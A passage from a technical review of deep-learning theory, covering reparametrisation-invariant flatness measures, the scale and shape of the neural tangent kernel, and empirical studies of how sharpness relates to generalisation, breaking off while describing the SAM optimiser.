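Balanced weights do not always have the smallest kernel, as the memorising network shows. Weight decay makes scalings more comparable between networks, but the measured kernel is still not necessarily the smallest possible for the function.

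### Measures that do not change with the scaling

Another response is to replace sharpness with a quantity that rescaling leaves unchanged. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiply the curvature within one chosen layer by the squared size of that layer's weights. If the layer has a single output and weight vector w, its relative flatness is

κ = ‖w‖² · Tr H_w

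where H_w contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to w. (Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum.) With several outputs, κ is the sum of (w_s · w_t) Tr H_(s,t) over all pairs of outputs s and t, where w_s contains the weights into output s and H_(s,t) the mixed second derivatives. In the two-weight network, using the layer that contains b, κ is 1 × 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 × 100 at (10, 0.1), so it is 1 in both cases.

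This choice follows from the fact that the chosen layer multiplies its features (the numbers that enter it) by its weights w. Increasing every feature by 1% therefore has the same effect as increasing every weight by 1%. Petzka and colleagues proved that if the features change in random directions by a fraction δ of their length, the training loss rises on average by at most about δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features.

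To extend this to new data, they assume that small changes in the features don't change the correct label and that the training examples represent the data well. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. In a synthetic experiment, the correlation between relative flatness and the gap vanished when labels were not locally constant.

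Relative flatness does not change when whole layers are rescaled, but it can change when one unit that feeds the chosen layer is. Take two features equal to 1 and two weights equal to 1, under the squared loss. The output is 2 and κ is 2 × 2 = 4. Making the first feature ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller keeps the output at 2 but raises κ to 1.01 × 101, or about 102. Petzka and colleagues repair this by first rescaling every feature to the same spread over the training set. (Their theorem divides by the variance, but only dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.)

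The Fisher-Rao norm of Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, uses all the layers at once. Its square is θᵀFθ, where θ is the vector of weights and F is the average of the outer products of the loss gradients. If the labels in this average come from the model's own predictions, F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predictions change as the weights change. In a ReLU network without biases and with L layers of weights, increasing all the weights by a small percentage increases the output by L times that percentage. For the squared loss with noise of variance 1, this gives

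θᵀFθ = L² · (average squared output)

The right-hand side contains the function and the depth but not the individual weights, so any two settings of the weights that compute the same function have the same norm. In the two-weight network, the norm is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The formula also shows a weakness of the norm. If the average runs over the training inputs, every network of the same depth that fits the targets exactly has the same norm, however wildly its output varies between those inputs. Liang and colleagues used the norm to bound the generalisation error of deep linear networks directly, but for ReLU networks they had to combine it with other norms.

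Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, wanted a measure that also survives non-linear changes of coordinates. Suppose a network stores a weight w as u³. At w = u = 1, the output responds three times as strongly to u as to w, so in the one-weight model f(x) = wx both the relative flatness and the squared Fisher-Rao norm become nine times larger. The information-geometric sharpness is

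(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢᵀ F† gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, F is the Fisher matrix, and F† is its pseudo-inverse, which inverts F only in the directions where F is not zero. It measures each gradient relative to changes in the predicted probabilities instead of changes in the weights. A change of coordinates alters gᵢ and F in ways that cancel.

| Measure | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one unit | Non-linear coordinates |
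|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel magnitude, sharpness | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Relative flatness | Unchanged | Can change without the repair | Changes |
| Fisher-Rao norm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Information-geometric sharpness | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last measure can lose all information about the kernel. If a classifier has enough weights for its training kernel matrix to have full rank, the gradients cancel completely and the formula reduces to

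Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i. For 1,000 examples with pᵢ = 0.99, the result is about 10 whatever the size of the kernel. It goes to zero for any such network that confidently fits its training labels, even if the labels are random. The measure is also expensive, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) left it out because the networks in that study were too large.

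Transformers have other symmetries of this kind besides ReLU scaling. Attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying the first by an invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if the second is adjusted to cancel it. *Hide & Seek* (2025) treats each set of equivalent weights as one point and measures sharpness on the resulting surface.

Many measures of flatness are invariant. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that any way of measuring distance gives an invariant flatness if it changes correctly with the coordinates. In the two-weight network, after the move to (10, 0.1), a change of 10 in a counts as one unit of length, and so does a change of 0.1 in b. The sharpness is then 2 again. But gradient descent does not rescale its steps in this way, so no invariant measure can determine whether it is stable. At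 a learning rate of 0.5, it is stable at (1, 1) and unstable at (10, 0.1), although any invariant measure has the same value at both points.

### Fisher-based sharpness and SGD

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* proposes the measure Tr(F⁻¹H), where H is the Hessian, and aims to show that SGD prefers minima where it is small. The paper proves that the measure does not change under smooth, invertible changes of the weights that preserve the function. The measure requires F to be invertible, but F computed on the training set cannot be invertible when the network has far more weights than outputs to fit.

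Under cross-entropy, F equals the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. Where the residual term is negligible, F⁻¹H is therefore the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of weights. Any difference in this trace between two minima of the same network must come from the residual, which does not contain the kernel.

Another gap in the argument about SGD is that, in the long-run distribution of the weights that the paper proposes, the mass of a basin depends only on the determinant of H. The paper acknowledges that inserting F afterwards is an algebraic rewriting. The proposed distribution also balances the pull of the gradient against the noise only if F is twice the identity matrix. The bound on test error is also a problem, because as printed it falls rather than rises as sharpness increases.

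The experiments support one assumption, that batch noise is strongest where F is large. The cosine similarity between the diagonals of the batch-noise matrix and F was at least 0.98. The paper estimates sharpness with a diagonal approximation that, unlike the full measure, is not exactly invariant. On MNIST, this estimate was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, so both measures gave the same ranking of the networks. On CIFAR-10, the rankings differed for SGD and Adam. The ordinary trace was lower for SGD, which was slightly more accurate, while the Fisher-based estimate was lower for Adam.

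### When an approximation loses the invariance

Approximations can also spoil relative flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a simpler upper bound that other researchers had used in its place for the last layer of a classifier. This proxy is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

where W contains the last layer's weights, h its input features and pₖ the predicted probability of class k. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class raises all the logits equally, so the probabilities do not change. The exact relative flatness does not change either, but the proxy can grow without limit.

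With one feature and two classes, for instance, the weights −1 and 1 give the same predictions as 9 and 11, but the squared norm rises from 2 to 202. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero gives 0 and 2 here, which doubles the proxy compared with −1 and 1. Opazo proved that subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights gives the smallest proxy among these equivalent weights, so the minimum is easy to compute for this symmetry.

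The choice matters if training uses the proxy. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks whose predictions were practically identical but whose proxies differed by a factor of 100. After one training step with the proxy in the objective, the predictions differed in every pair. In the five pairs of fully trained image classifiers, at least one probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred version, the predictions in each pair stayed equal almost to machine precision.

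These shifts were deliberately extreme. In five classifiers that Opazo trained without artificial shifts, the proxy started only 10 to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought the two together. This supports the argument that ordinary training avoids the most extreme equivalent weights, at least for this symmetry.

A second result corrects a guarantee about how far the features can move before the loss rises noticeably. Other researchers had derived the guarantee from the proxy by assuming that the gradient of every example is zero at a minimum, although only the average gradient has to be. In Opazo's counterexample, the same input has label 1 twice and label 0 once. At the minimum, a 1% change in the input raises the loss on label 1 by more than 210 times the formula's limit. The correction adds the missing gradient term and uses differences between the class weights, which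 stay the same when all the class weights shift equally.

### What a measured kernel can show

A kernel measured at one setting of the weights is an upper bound on the smallest kernel with which the same architecture can compute the function, so a small kernel can rule out functions that need a large one. In the two-weight network, a kernel of 2 at x = 1 shows that the slope is between −1 and 1, while a kernel of 100 allows any slope between −50 and 50.

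Before comparing two networks, one can rescale the layers of each to make its kernel as small as possible. This tightens the upper bound, but other weights that compute the same function may have an even smaller kernel.

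## Scale and shape of the kernel in very wide networks

The kernel of a very wide network hardly changes during training, so a short formula gives the function that the network learns. Any constant that multiplies the whole kernel cancels out of this formula. Some very deep networks of this kind have a kernel that grows exponentially with depth, and they fail completely on new data. Because the kernel's size cancels out, this failure must come from its shape.

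### The function that training reaches

Suppose that the kernel stays fixed, the loss is the squared loss and the steps are very small. Let f(X) be the vector of outputs on the n training inputs, y the vector of labels, and t the number of steps times the learning rate. Then

df(X)/dt = −(1/n) Θ(X, X) (f(X) − y)

Along an eigenvector of the training kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as e^(−λt/n). The output at a new input x follows the same equation with Θ(x, X), the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, in place of Θ(X, X). Over the whole of training, the errors add up to n Θ(X, X)⁻¹ times their initial values. If the network starts with an output of zero everywhere, its final prediction is therefore

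f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

Training a very wide network amounts to kernel regression. If the kernel becomes 100 times larger, the row of kernel values between the test input and the training inputs grows by a factor of 100, the inverse of the training kernel matrix shrinks by the same factor, and the prediction stays the same. The largest stable learning rate also falls by a factor of 100, but with a learning rate 100 times smaller, the network with the larger kernel makes the same predictions as the original at every step.

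### When the size matters

The constant no longer cancels if training includes a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. With a penalty of strength γ, the prediction becomes Θ(x, X)(Θ(X, X) + nγI)⁻¹y. This is kernel ridge regression. Along each eigenvector of Θ(X, X), the network fits a fraction λ/(λ + nγ) of the labels' component, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ = 1 and nγ = 1, it fits half. Making the kernel 100 times larger raises this to 99%, the same as making γ 100 times smaller.

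Stopping early has a similar effect, because the fraction fitted by time t is 1 − e^(−λt/n). A kernel 100 times larger has the same effect as training for 100 times as long. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review how this affects the error when labels are noisy. Up to constants, the error in their setting is

t^(−s) + t^(1/β)/n

where s is larger for targets that suit the kernel better, and the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls off as i^(−β). The left-hand term comes from the part of the target that training has not yet fitted, and the right-hand term from fitted noise. With s = 1 and β = 2, making the kernel 100 times larger at a fixed stopping time divides the left-hand term by 100 and multiplies the right-hand term by 10. A large kernel can then hurt generalisation, but stopping earlier removes the effect.

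Real networks rarely start with an output of zero. For an initial function f₀, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the final prediction as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

A constant in front of the kernel still cancels here. But a common way to enlarge the kernel is to scale up the network's output, which also scales up f₀. Multiplying the output by 10 makes the kernel 100 times larger and f₀ 10 times larger. Training removes f₀ at the training inputs, but at other inputs it removes only the part that kernel regression can predict from f₀'s values at the training inputs. The error from the part that remains is therefore also 10 times larger.

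This leftover can be serious even at the usual scale. Li and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Chen and others that the error of wide, fully connected networks with standard random weights shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 20 times as much data.

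### Order and chaos

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how the fixed kernel changes with depth, mainly for activation functions like tanh. The result depends on a factor χ, by which a layer with random weights multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs. Larger initial weights generally make χ larger. If p_L is the kernel's diagonal entry Θ(x, x) in a network of L layers, then

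p_(L+1) = q + χ·p_L

The new layer's own weights contribute q, the typical squared size of the sums that a layer computes. The earlier layers contribute the rest.

In the chaotic phase, χ is above 1 and the diagonal grows exponentially with depth. Two clearly different inputs settle at a fixed correlation as they pass through the layers. The factor for such a pair is below 1, so its off-diagonal kernel entry approaches a finite value, which is the same for every pair. The kernel matrix divided by its diagonal value therefore approaches the identity. With q = 1, χ = 1.5 and an off-diagonal limit of 1, the diagonal is about 874 after 15 layers and 383,500 after 30.

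The kernel entries between a new input x and the training inputs X are all off-diagonal, so the row Θ(x, X) stays finite while Θ(X, X)⁻¹ shrinks exponentially, and the prediction goes to zero. It goes to zero even faster if the labels average zero, because the entries of the row become equal and the labels cancel. The network still fits every training example exactly, so its output must drop from the label to almost zero within a short distance of each training input. This is the kind of steep, badly behaved function that the original argument is about.

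In the ordered phase, χ is below 1, all inputs end up looking alike, and every kernel entry approaches q/(1 − χ). The eigenvalues that separate one example from another shrink exponentially, so training takes exponentially long. But given enough time, the network can generalise, because the small differences between entries shrink at the same rate in Θ(x, X) as in Θ(X, X), so the shrinkage also cancels.

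At χ = 1, on the critical line, the diagonal grows as qL and the off-diagonal entries as qL/3. This linear growth matches the kernel size that Jacot treats as normal for a network of depth L. For a fixed training set, the phases compare as follows:

| | Chaotic | Critical | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | Grows exponentially with depth | Grows linearly | Stays bounded |
| Other eigenvalues | Grow exponentially | Grow linearly | Shrink exponentially |
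| Largest divided by smallest | Approaches 1 | Approaches about n/2 | Grows exponentially |
| Predictions on new inputs | Shrink exponentially | Shrink as 1/L | Approach a limit that depends on the data |

The slow decay on the critical line may explain why networks initialised there can still generalise with thousands of layers. Convolutional networks behave almost identically unless they average over image positions before the output. This averaging lets chaotic networks generalise at slightly greater depth, but it makes ordered ones harder to train.

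Xiao and colleagues tested the theory by training finite-width convolutional networks with SGD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight variance. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only about 10% test accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth while generalisation improved. They set each network's learning rate in inverse proportion to its top kernel eigenvalue, so overly large steps do not explain why the chaotic networks generalised poorly.

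### Large entries or lost similarities?

In the chaotic phase, the kernel becomes large and also loses its information about which inputs are similar. An example with two training inputs can separate these effects. Let their labels be 1 and −1, and let the training kernel matrix have p on the diagonal and r off it. The label vector (1, −1) is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue p − r, so the prediction at a new input x is

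f(x) = (Θ(x, x₁) − Θ(x, x₂)) / (p − r)

Suppose x resembles x₁, with kernel values of 0.9 and 0.5, while p = 1 and r = 0.5. The prediction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The other rows change this kernel in different ways:

| Kernel | p | r | Values at x | Top eigenvalue | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| All entries × 100 | 100 | 50 | 90, 50 | 150 | 0.8 |
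| Only the diagonal × 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.004 |
| All but the diagonal ÷ 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.009, 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.004 |
| Nearly constant | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9998, 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.8 |

The kernel with the largest top eigenvalue predicts as well as the original, while the kernel with the smallest fails. The quality of the predictions depends on how the difference between the two values at x compares with p − r. The last row resembles the ordered phase, where the differences are tiny but still in proportion.

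Xiao and colleagues make the same point with the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h), whose diagonal is always 1, so changing the width h never makes the kernel large. The kernel approaches the identity when h is very small, as in the chaotic phase, and becomes nearly constant when h is very large, as in the ordered phase.

For new inputs, increasing only the diagonal of the training matrix has the same effect as adding a ridge penalty, since both add a multiple of the identity before the inversion. The chaotic phase therefore acts like a very large penalty, except that the network still fits the training labels through narrow spikes. A moderate diagonal increase can help generalisation. Li and colleagues cite 2024 work by Haas and others, who added a spike to an ordinary kernel and found that exact fits to noisy labels then generalised well. A very steep function can therefore generalise well if its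 steep parts are narrow enough.

Sharpness can also mislead when comparing the phases. With 1,000 examples, the 15-layer chaotic network has a trace of 874 per example but a sharpness of only about 1.9, because the gradients of different examples are almost perpendicular. A deep ordered network with q = 1 and χ = 0.8 has a sharpness of about 5, because its gradients nearly all point the same way. The chaotic network becomes much sharper only at greater depth, with a sharpness of about 385 at 30 layers.

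Predictions can also collapse because depth increases while the dataset stays the same size. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that an infinitely wide ReLU network still makes useful predictions on large datasets if depth grows slowly enough with the number of examples and training stops at a suitable time.

### Labels along the large eigenvalues

The kernel's shape also has to suit the labels. The smallest weight change that moves the training outputs from zero to y has squared length

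yᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ

where vᵢ is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. If the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, a small change is enough. Alignment is the degree to which they do.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, turned this quantity into a bound on test loss. They considered very wide two-layer ReLU networks that start with small weights and train only the first layer. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the output does, the test loss is at most

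√(2 yᵀ Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y / n)

plus a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A larger kernel seems to improve this bound, but the theorem leaves no room for one. Its inputs have length 1, which fixes every diagonal entry at ½ and the trace at n/2. For a kernel of any size, a classical argument gives (2/n)√(Tr Θ(X, X) · yᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹y) as the main term, and here a constant factor cancels again.

With 1,000 examples and labels of ±1, the bound is 0.14 if the labels lie entirely along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 100. In the chaotic limit, rescaled to match the theorem's diagonal, the kernel matrix is half the identity matrix. The bound is then 2 for any labels, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

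Arora and colleagues computed the alignment for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly across all the eigenvectors. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the bound rose along with the test error. The true labels were also faster to learn, because errors shrink faster along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

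In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) measured this alignment more precisely in five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Outside the top few eigenvalues, (vᵢ · y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ². To see why, consider two inputs separated by a small angle θ. The eigenvector that separates them has an eigenvalue of order θ. If similar inputs have similar labels, the two labels differ by at most order θ, so the squared projection is at most of order θ².

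From this pattern they derive a bound on test loss of order Tr Θ(X, X)/n. This does not imply that a larger kernel generalises worse, because the constant c in (vᵢ · y)² = cλᵢ² depends on the kernel's size. Making the kernel 100 times larger divides c by 10,000, so c·Tr Θ(X, X), which equals yᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹y, falls by a factor of 100. Moreover, Tr Θ(X, X)/n is always ½ in the setting of Arora and colleagues.

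If the pattern held for every eigenvalue and the labels were ±1, c would be n/Σλᵢ² and the bound of Arora and colleagues would become √(2 Tr Θ(X, X)/Σλᵢ²). For a fixed trace, having a few large eigenvalues make up most of it lowers this bound but makes the loss sharper. A larger top eigenvalue can therefore be a good sign for generalisation when the labels are well aligned.

A kernel that is poorly aligned with the target can make a task unlearnable, whatever the kernel's size. Li and colleagues review results for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. With about d^1.5 examples (1,000 when d = 100), such a kernel can learn only the linear part of the target.

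In networks whose kernel changes, training can improve the alignment. Jiang and colleagues compared learning rates after the same amount of training, measured as steps times learning rate. Larger rates gave lower test loss, and more of the improvement came while sharpness fell and the alignment shifted.

### The condition number

The condition number κ of the kernel matrix, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, is also independent of the kernel's size. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, derive a bound that contains it. Their general result limits the generalisation gap by adding up the squared loss gradients of the training examples over the whole of training. If the kernel's eigenvalues stay within fixed limits and training runs to convergence, the main term is at most

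√(2κ · ‖f₀(X) − y‖²/n)

Chen and colleagues conclude that a smaller condition number, κ, gives faster training and better generalisation. Their bound holds in the chaotic phase, where κ approaches 1 and networks perform at chance level, but it gives no information there. If the network starts at zero and the labels are ±1, the expression in the bound is √(2κ), which is at least 1.41, while the loss in their theorem cannot exceed 1. In the ordered phase κ is very large, although the network can generalise once trained.

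The condition number predicts generalisation poorly here because it does not depend on the labels. The sum of gradients in the general bound does depend on them, and it worked better in experiments. On 4,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the sum tracked the generalisation gap of a two-layer network during training. It also rose as Chen and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones.

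### Regression with the kernels of pretrained networks

Kernel regression can also use the kernel of a real, finite network. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, computed their kernels on new datasets and used these for ridge regression. The test errors came fairly close to those of fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on the new task:

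| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Regression on last-layer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | 19.0% | 33.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Food-101 | 15.3% | 21.3% | 33.7% |

They then tested measures for predicting test error from training data alone, varying the number of examples and the ridge penalty. One was the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √n. Without a ridge penalty, this equals √(yᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹y/n), the quantity in the bound of Arora and colleagues apart from a constant. It correlated negatively with test error in all five combinations of network and dataset, with coefficients between −0.48 and −0.79. More data reduced the error but increased this measure. Although the measure can separate true labels from random ones, it can therefore still give the wrong trend for dataset size.

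A measure based only on the eigenvalues had correlations from 0.08 to 0.98. The most reliable measure was generalised cross-validation, a statistical method from the 1970s, with correlations of at least 0.979. It averages nγ/(λᵢ + nγ), the fraction that the ridge penalty leaves unfitted, over the eigenvalues λᵢ, then predicts the test error by dividing the training error by the square of that average. If the training error is 0.01 and the average fraction is 0.2, the predicted test error is 0.25. Multiplying the kernel and γ by the same constant does not change this prediction.

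Wei and colleagues also compared kernels before and after pretraining. The eigenvalues fell off more slowly after pretraining, so the kernel was spread over more directions, contrary to what one might expect. The pretrained kernels still generalised better, because they were better aligned with the labels. On CIFAR-100, ten times as much data reduced the error by about 3% with the kernel of a randomly initialised network and by about 25% with the kernel of a pretrained one.

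## What measurements of trained networks show

Most of the evidence for a link between large kernels and poor generalisation comes from measurements of the loss surface, not of the kernel itself. Researchers train many networks, measure how sharp each minimum is, and compare sharpness with accuracy on new data. Their findings conflict, sometimes on the same images and with the same measure of sharpness. Much of the conflict comes from which networks they compare and how confidently those networks fitted their training data.

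### The early correlations

In 2017, Keskar and colleagues reported that larger training batches tended to give sharper minima and larger errors on new data. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) summarises later work that found sharpness also varied with the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared many quantities that might predict generalisation, and those based on sharpness correlated with it most strongly.

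These correlations do not establish that sharpness causes poor generalisation. The batch size and the learning rate determine which minima are too sharp for training to settle in, but they also affect how noisy the steps are and how far the weights move. If small batches improve generalisation for some other reason, networks trained with them will still reach flatter minima and be more accurate.

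In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues found exceptions to the correlation between sharpness and generalisation. Vardhan and colleagues cite the study as showing that this correlation depends on the choice of model. Shoham and colleagues cite it for cases in which networks with a larger top Hessian eigenvalue had a smaller generalisation gap.

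### Networks with the same starting point

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, compares networks that start from the same weights, see the data in the same order and differ only in their regularisation. The networks are trained with weight decay, data augmentation (random rotation and cropping of the images), the optimiser SAM or combinations of these, and an unregularised network serves as the baseline. Ten starting points, six training methods and four combinations of batch size and learning rate give 240 minima on CIFAR-10 for each of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG19.

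The table shows averages for ResNet-18 at one of the four settings. For both the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness, a larger value means a sharper minimum.

| Training | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 0.13 | 89 |
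| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The networks become sharper and more accurate from top to bottom, although weight decay alone did not significantly improve accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues report a similar overall pattern for VGG19, for a vision transformer and on the harder CIFAR-100. Rescaling whole layers changes neither measure, so the objection of Dinh and colleagues cannot explain the result.

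Lower confidence may explain a good part of it. Adding the gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which was 100% for the baseline, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM. Under cross-entropy, each wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. The training loss with augmentation was therefore at least 0.007, about 70 times the baseline's 0.0001.

Relative flatness can depend strongly on training loss. For a two-class classifier with one feature and one weight in its last layer, it equals m²p(1 − p) if every example has margin m and the correct class has probability p. At a training loss of 0.0001, the margin is 9.2 and the relative flatness is 0.0085. At a loss of 0.007, the margin is 5.0 and the relative flatness is 0.17, twenty times larger. A measure that is invariant to rescaling can therefore still shrink towards zero as a classifier becomes confident.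 The same effect occurred in Granziol's experiments with weight decay. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave all the networks the same training budget, so they compared them at different training losses.

Their experiment with random labels shows how misleading the comparison can be. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with some or all of the labels randomised, until it fitted every training label. With entirely random labels, the relative flatness was 47, compared with 34 for correct labels and 4,971 for the most accurate network in the table. Lower values indicate flatter minima, so by this measure the network that had memorised random labels was about a hundred times flatter than the most accurate one.

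The Fisher-Rao norm rose far more in the same experiment, from 0.03 to 283. But Mason-Williams and colleagues computed it from the gradient of the loss on the original, correct labels. A network that has memorised a wrong label gives the correct one a very low probability, which makes this gradient large. The norm may therefore have reflected the number of mistakes more than the curvature.

On a simpler task, networks that memorised random labels were the sharpest. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, sharpness rose, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. Closer classes need a steeper function, so some of the sharpness came from the task itself. When they randomised labels instead, accuracy tended to fall and relative flatness (for which higher values mean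 a sharper minimum) reached values orders of magnitude higher.

### Pooling different kinds of runs

A correlation can change sign when a study pools networks that differ in more than one way, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose two networks trained without data augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and generalisation gaps of 27 and 29 points, while two trained with it have sharpness 100 and 200 and gaps of 9 and 11 points. The sharper network in each pair has the larger gap, but across all four networks, the two sharpest have the smallest gaps.

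Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter minima strongly correlated with smaller generalisation gaps among their unregularised networks, but found no such correlation among networks trained with augmentation and SAM. Learning rate and batch size also shifted the sharpness of whole groups of networks, so a study that mixes these settings may mostly measure their effects.

Mixing optimisers causes a similar problem. Čović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs for each optimiser. At a fixed learning rate, the correlation between sharpness and the gap ranged from 0.27 for Adam to 0.49 for SGD. They also measured adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss when larger weights are allowed to change more, which makes the measure insensitive to rescaling. Its correlations were higher, from 0.45 to 0.69, but even the highest accounts for only about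 half of the variation between runs.

The averages for each optimiser tell a different story. (The figures for Muon are for the more accurate of two variants.)

| Learning rate | Optimiser | Adaptive sharpness (× 100) | Gap (points) | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Muon | 0.82 | 7 | 90% |
| Fixed | SGD | 2.06 | 7 | 80% |
| Fixed | Adam | 1.93 | 4 | 87% |
| Decaying | Muon | 0.71 | 6 | 94% |
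| Decaying | SGD | 0.32 | 6 | 92% |
| Decaying | Adam | 0.56 | 7 | 92% |

With a fixed learning rate, SGD's minima were 2.5 times as sharp as Muon's, but the two optimisers had the same generalisation gap. With a decaying learning rate, Muon had the sharpest minima and the highest accuracy.

The decaying rate also removed the correlation within each optimiser, possibly because the runs had become too similar. The standard deviation of the gap was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 5.1 points at a fixed rate, which left little variation for any measure to explain. The correlation would have been most useful with the decaying schedule, which is closer to ordinary practice.

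### Training networks to be sharp

Changing the sharpness on purpose is a more direct test. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) began with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Relative flatness, a measure that is lower for flatter minima, stayed high while the network was memorising, then dropped sharply at about the time it began to generalise.

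Because the two events could have a common cause, Han and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed at around 60% with this reward, compared with about 78% without it. A vision transformer on 100 classes of ImageNet reached about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered and the relative flatness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.9. As a control, they discouraged neural collapse, the tight clustering of each class's features, and this changed neither accuracy nor relative flatness.

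Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mason-Williams and colleagues, whose most accurate classifier among matched networks had a relative flatness of 4,971. The two studies found opposite trends, although they estimated relative flatness differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

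Much of this is probably due to how each study raised the sharpness. Augmentation raises it as a side effect of giving the network more varied images to fit. Han and colleagues reward the measure directly, and the simplest way for a network to increase it is by making uncertain predictions on the training data. They acknowledge that the reward works well only when predictions are uncertain, and therefore conflicts with cross-entropy. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this conflict rather than from sharpness.

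Their theory shows the same weakness. For a classifier with complete neural collapse, they prove that relative flatness falls exponentially as the last layer's weights grow, even though the predicted classes stay the same. They also used a closed-form upper bound instead of the exact measure. Opazo later showed that such a bound can grow without any change in the predictions, so training could in principle increase the reward without changing the function the network computes.

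The opposite intervention, encouraging a small relative flatness, has had less effect. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which it did not substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that SGD already favours flat minima, which would leave little to gain.

### What SAM changes

SAM is the best-known optimiser designed to find flat minima. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, describe its step in two parts. SAM finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss most, then lowers the loss at that worst point. In practice, one gradient gives the direction of the change and a second gives the update:

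ε = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε)

The radius ρ sets how far from the current weights SAM searches for a higher loss. Each step needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step of ordinary gradient descent.

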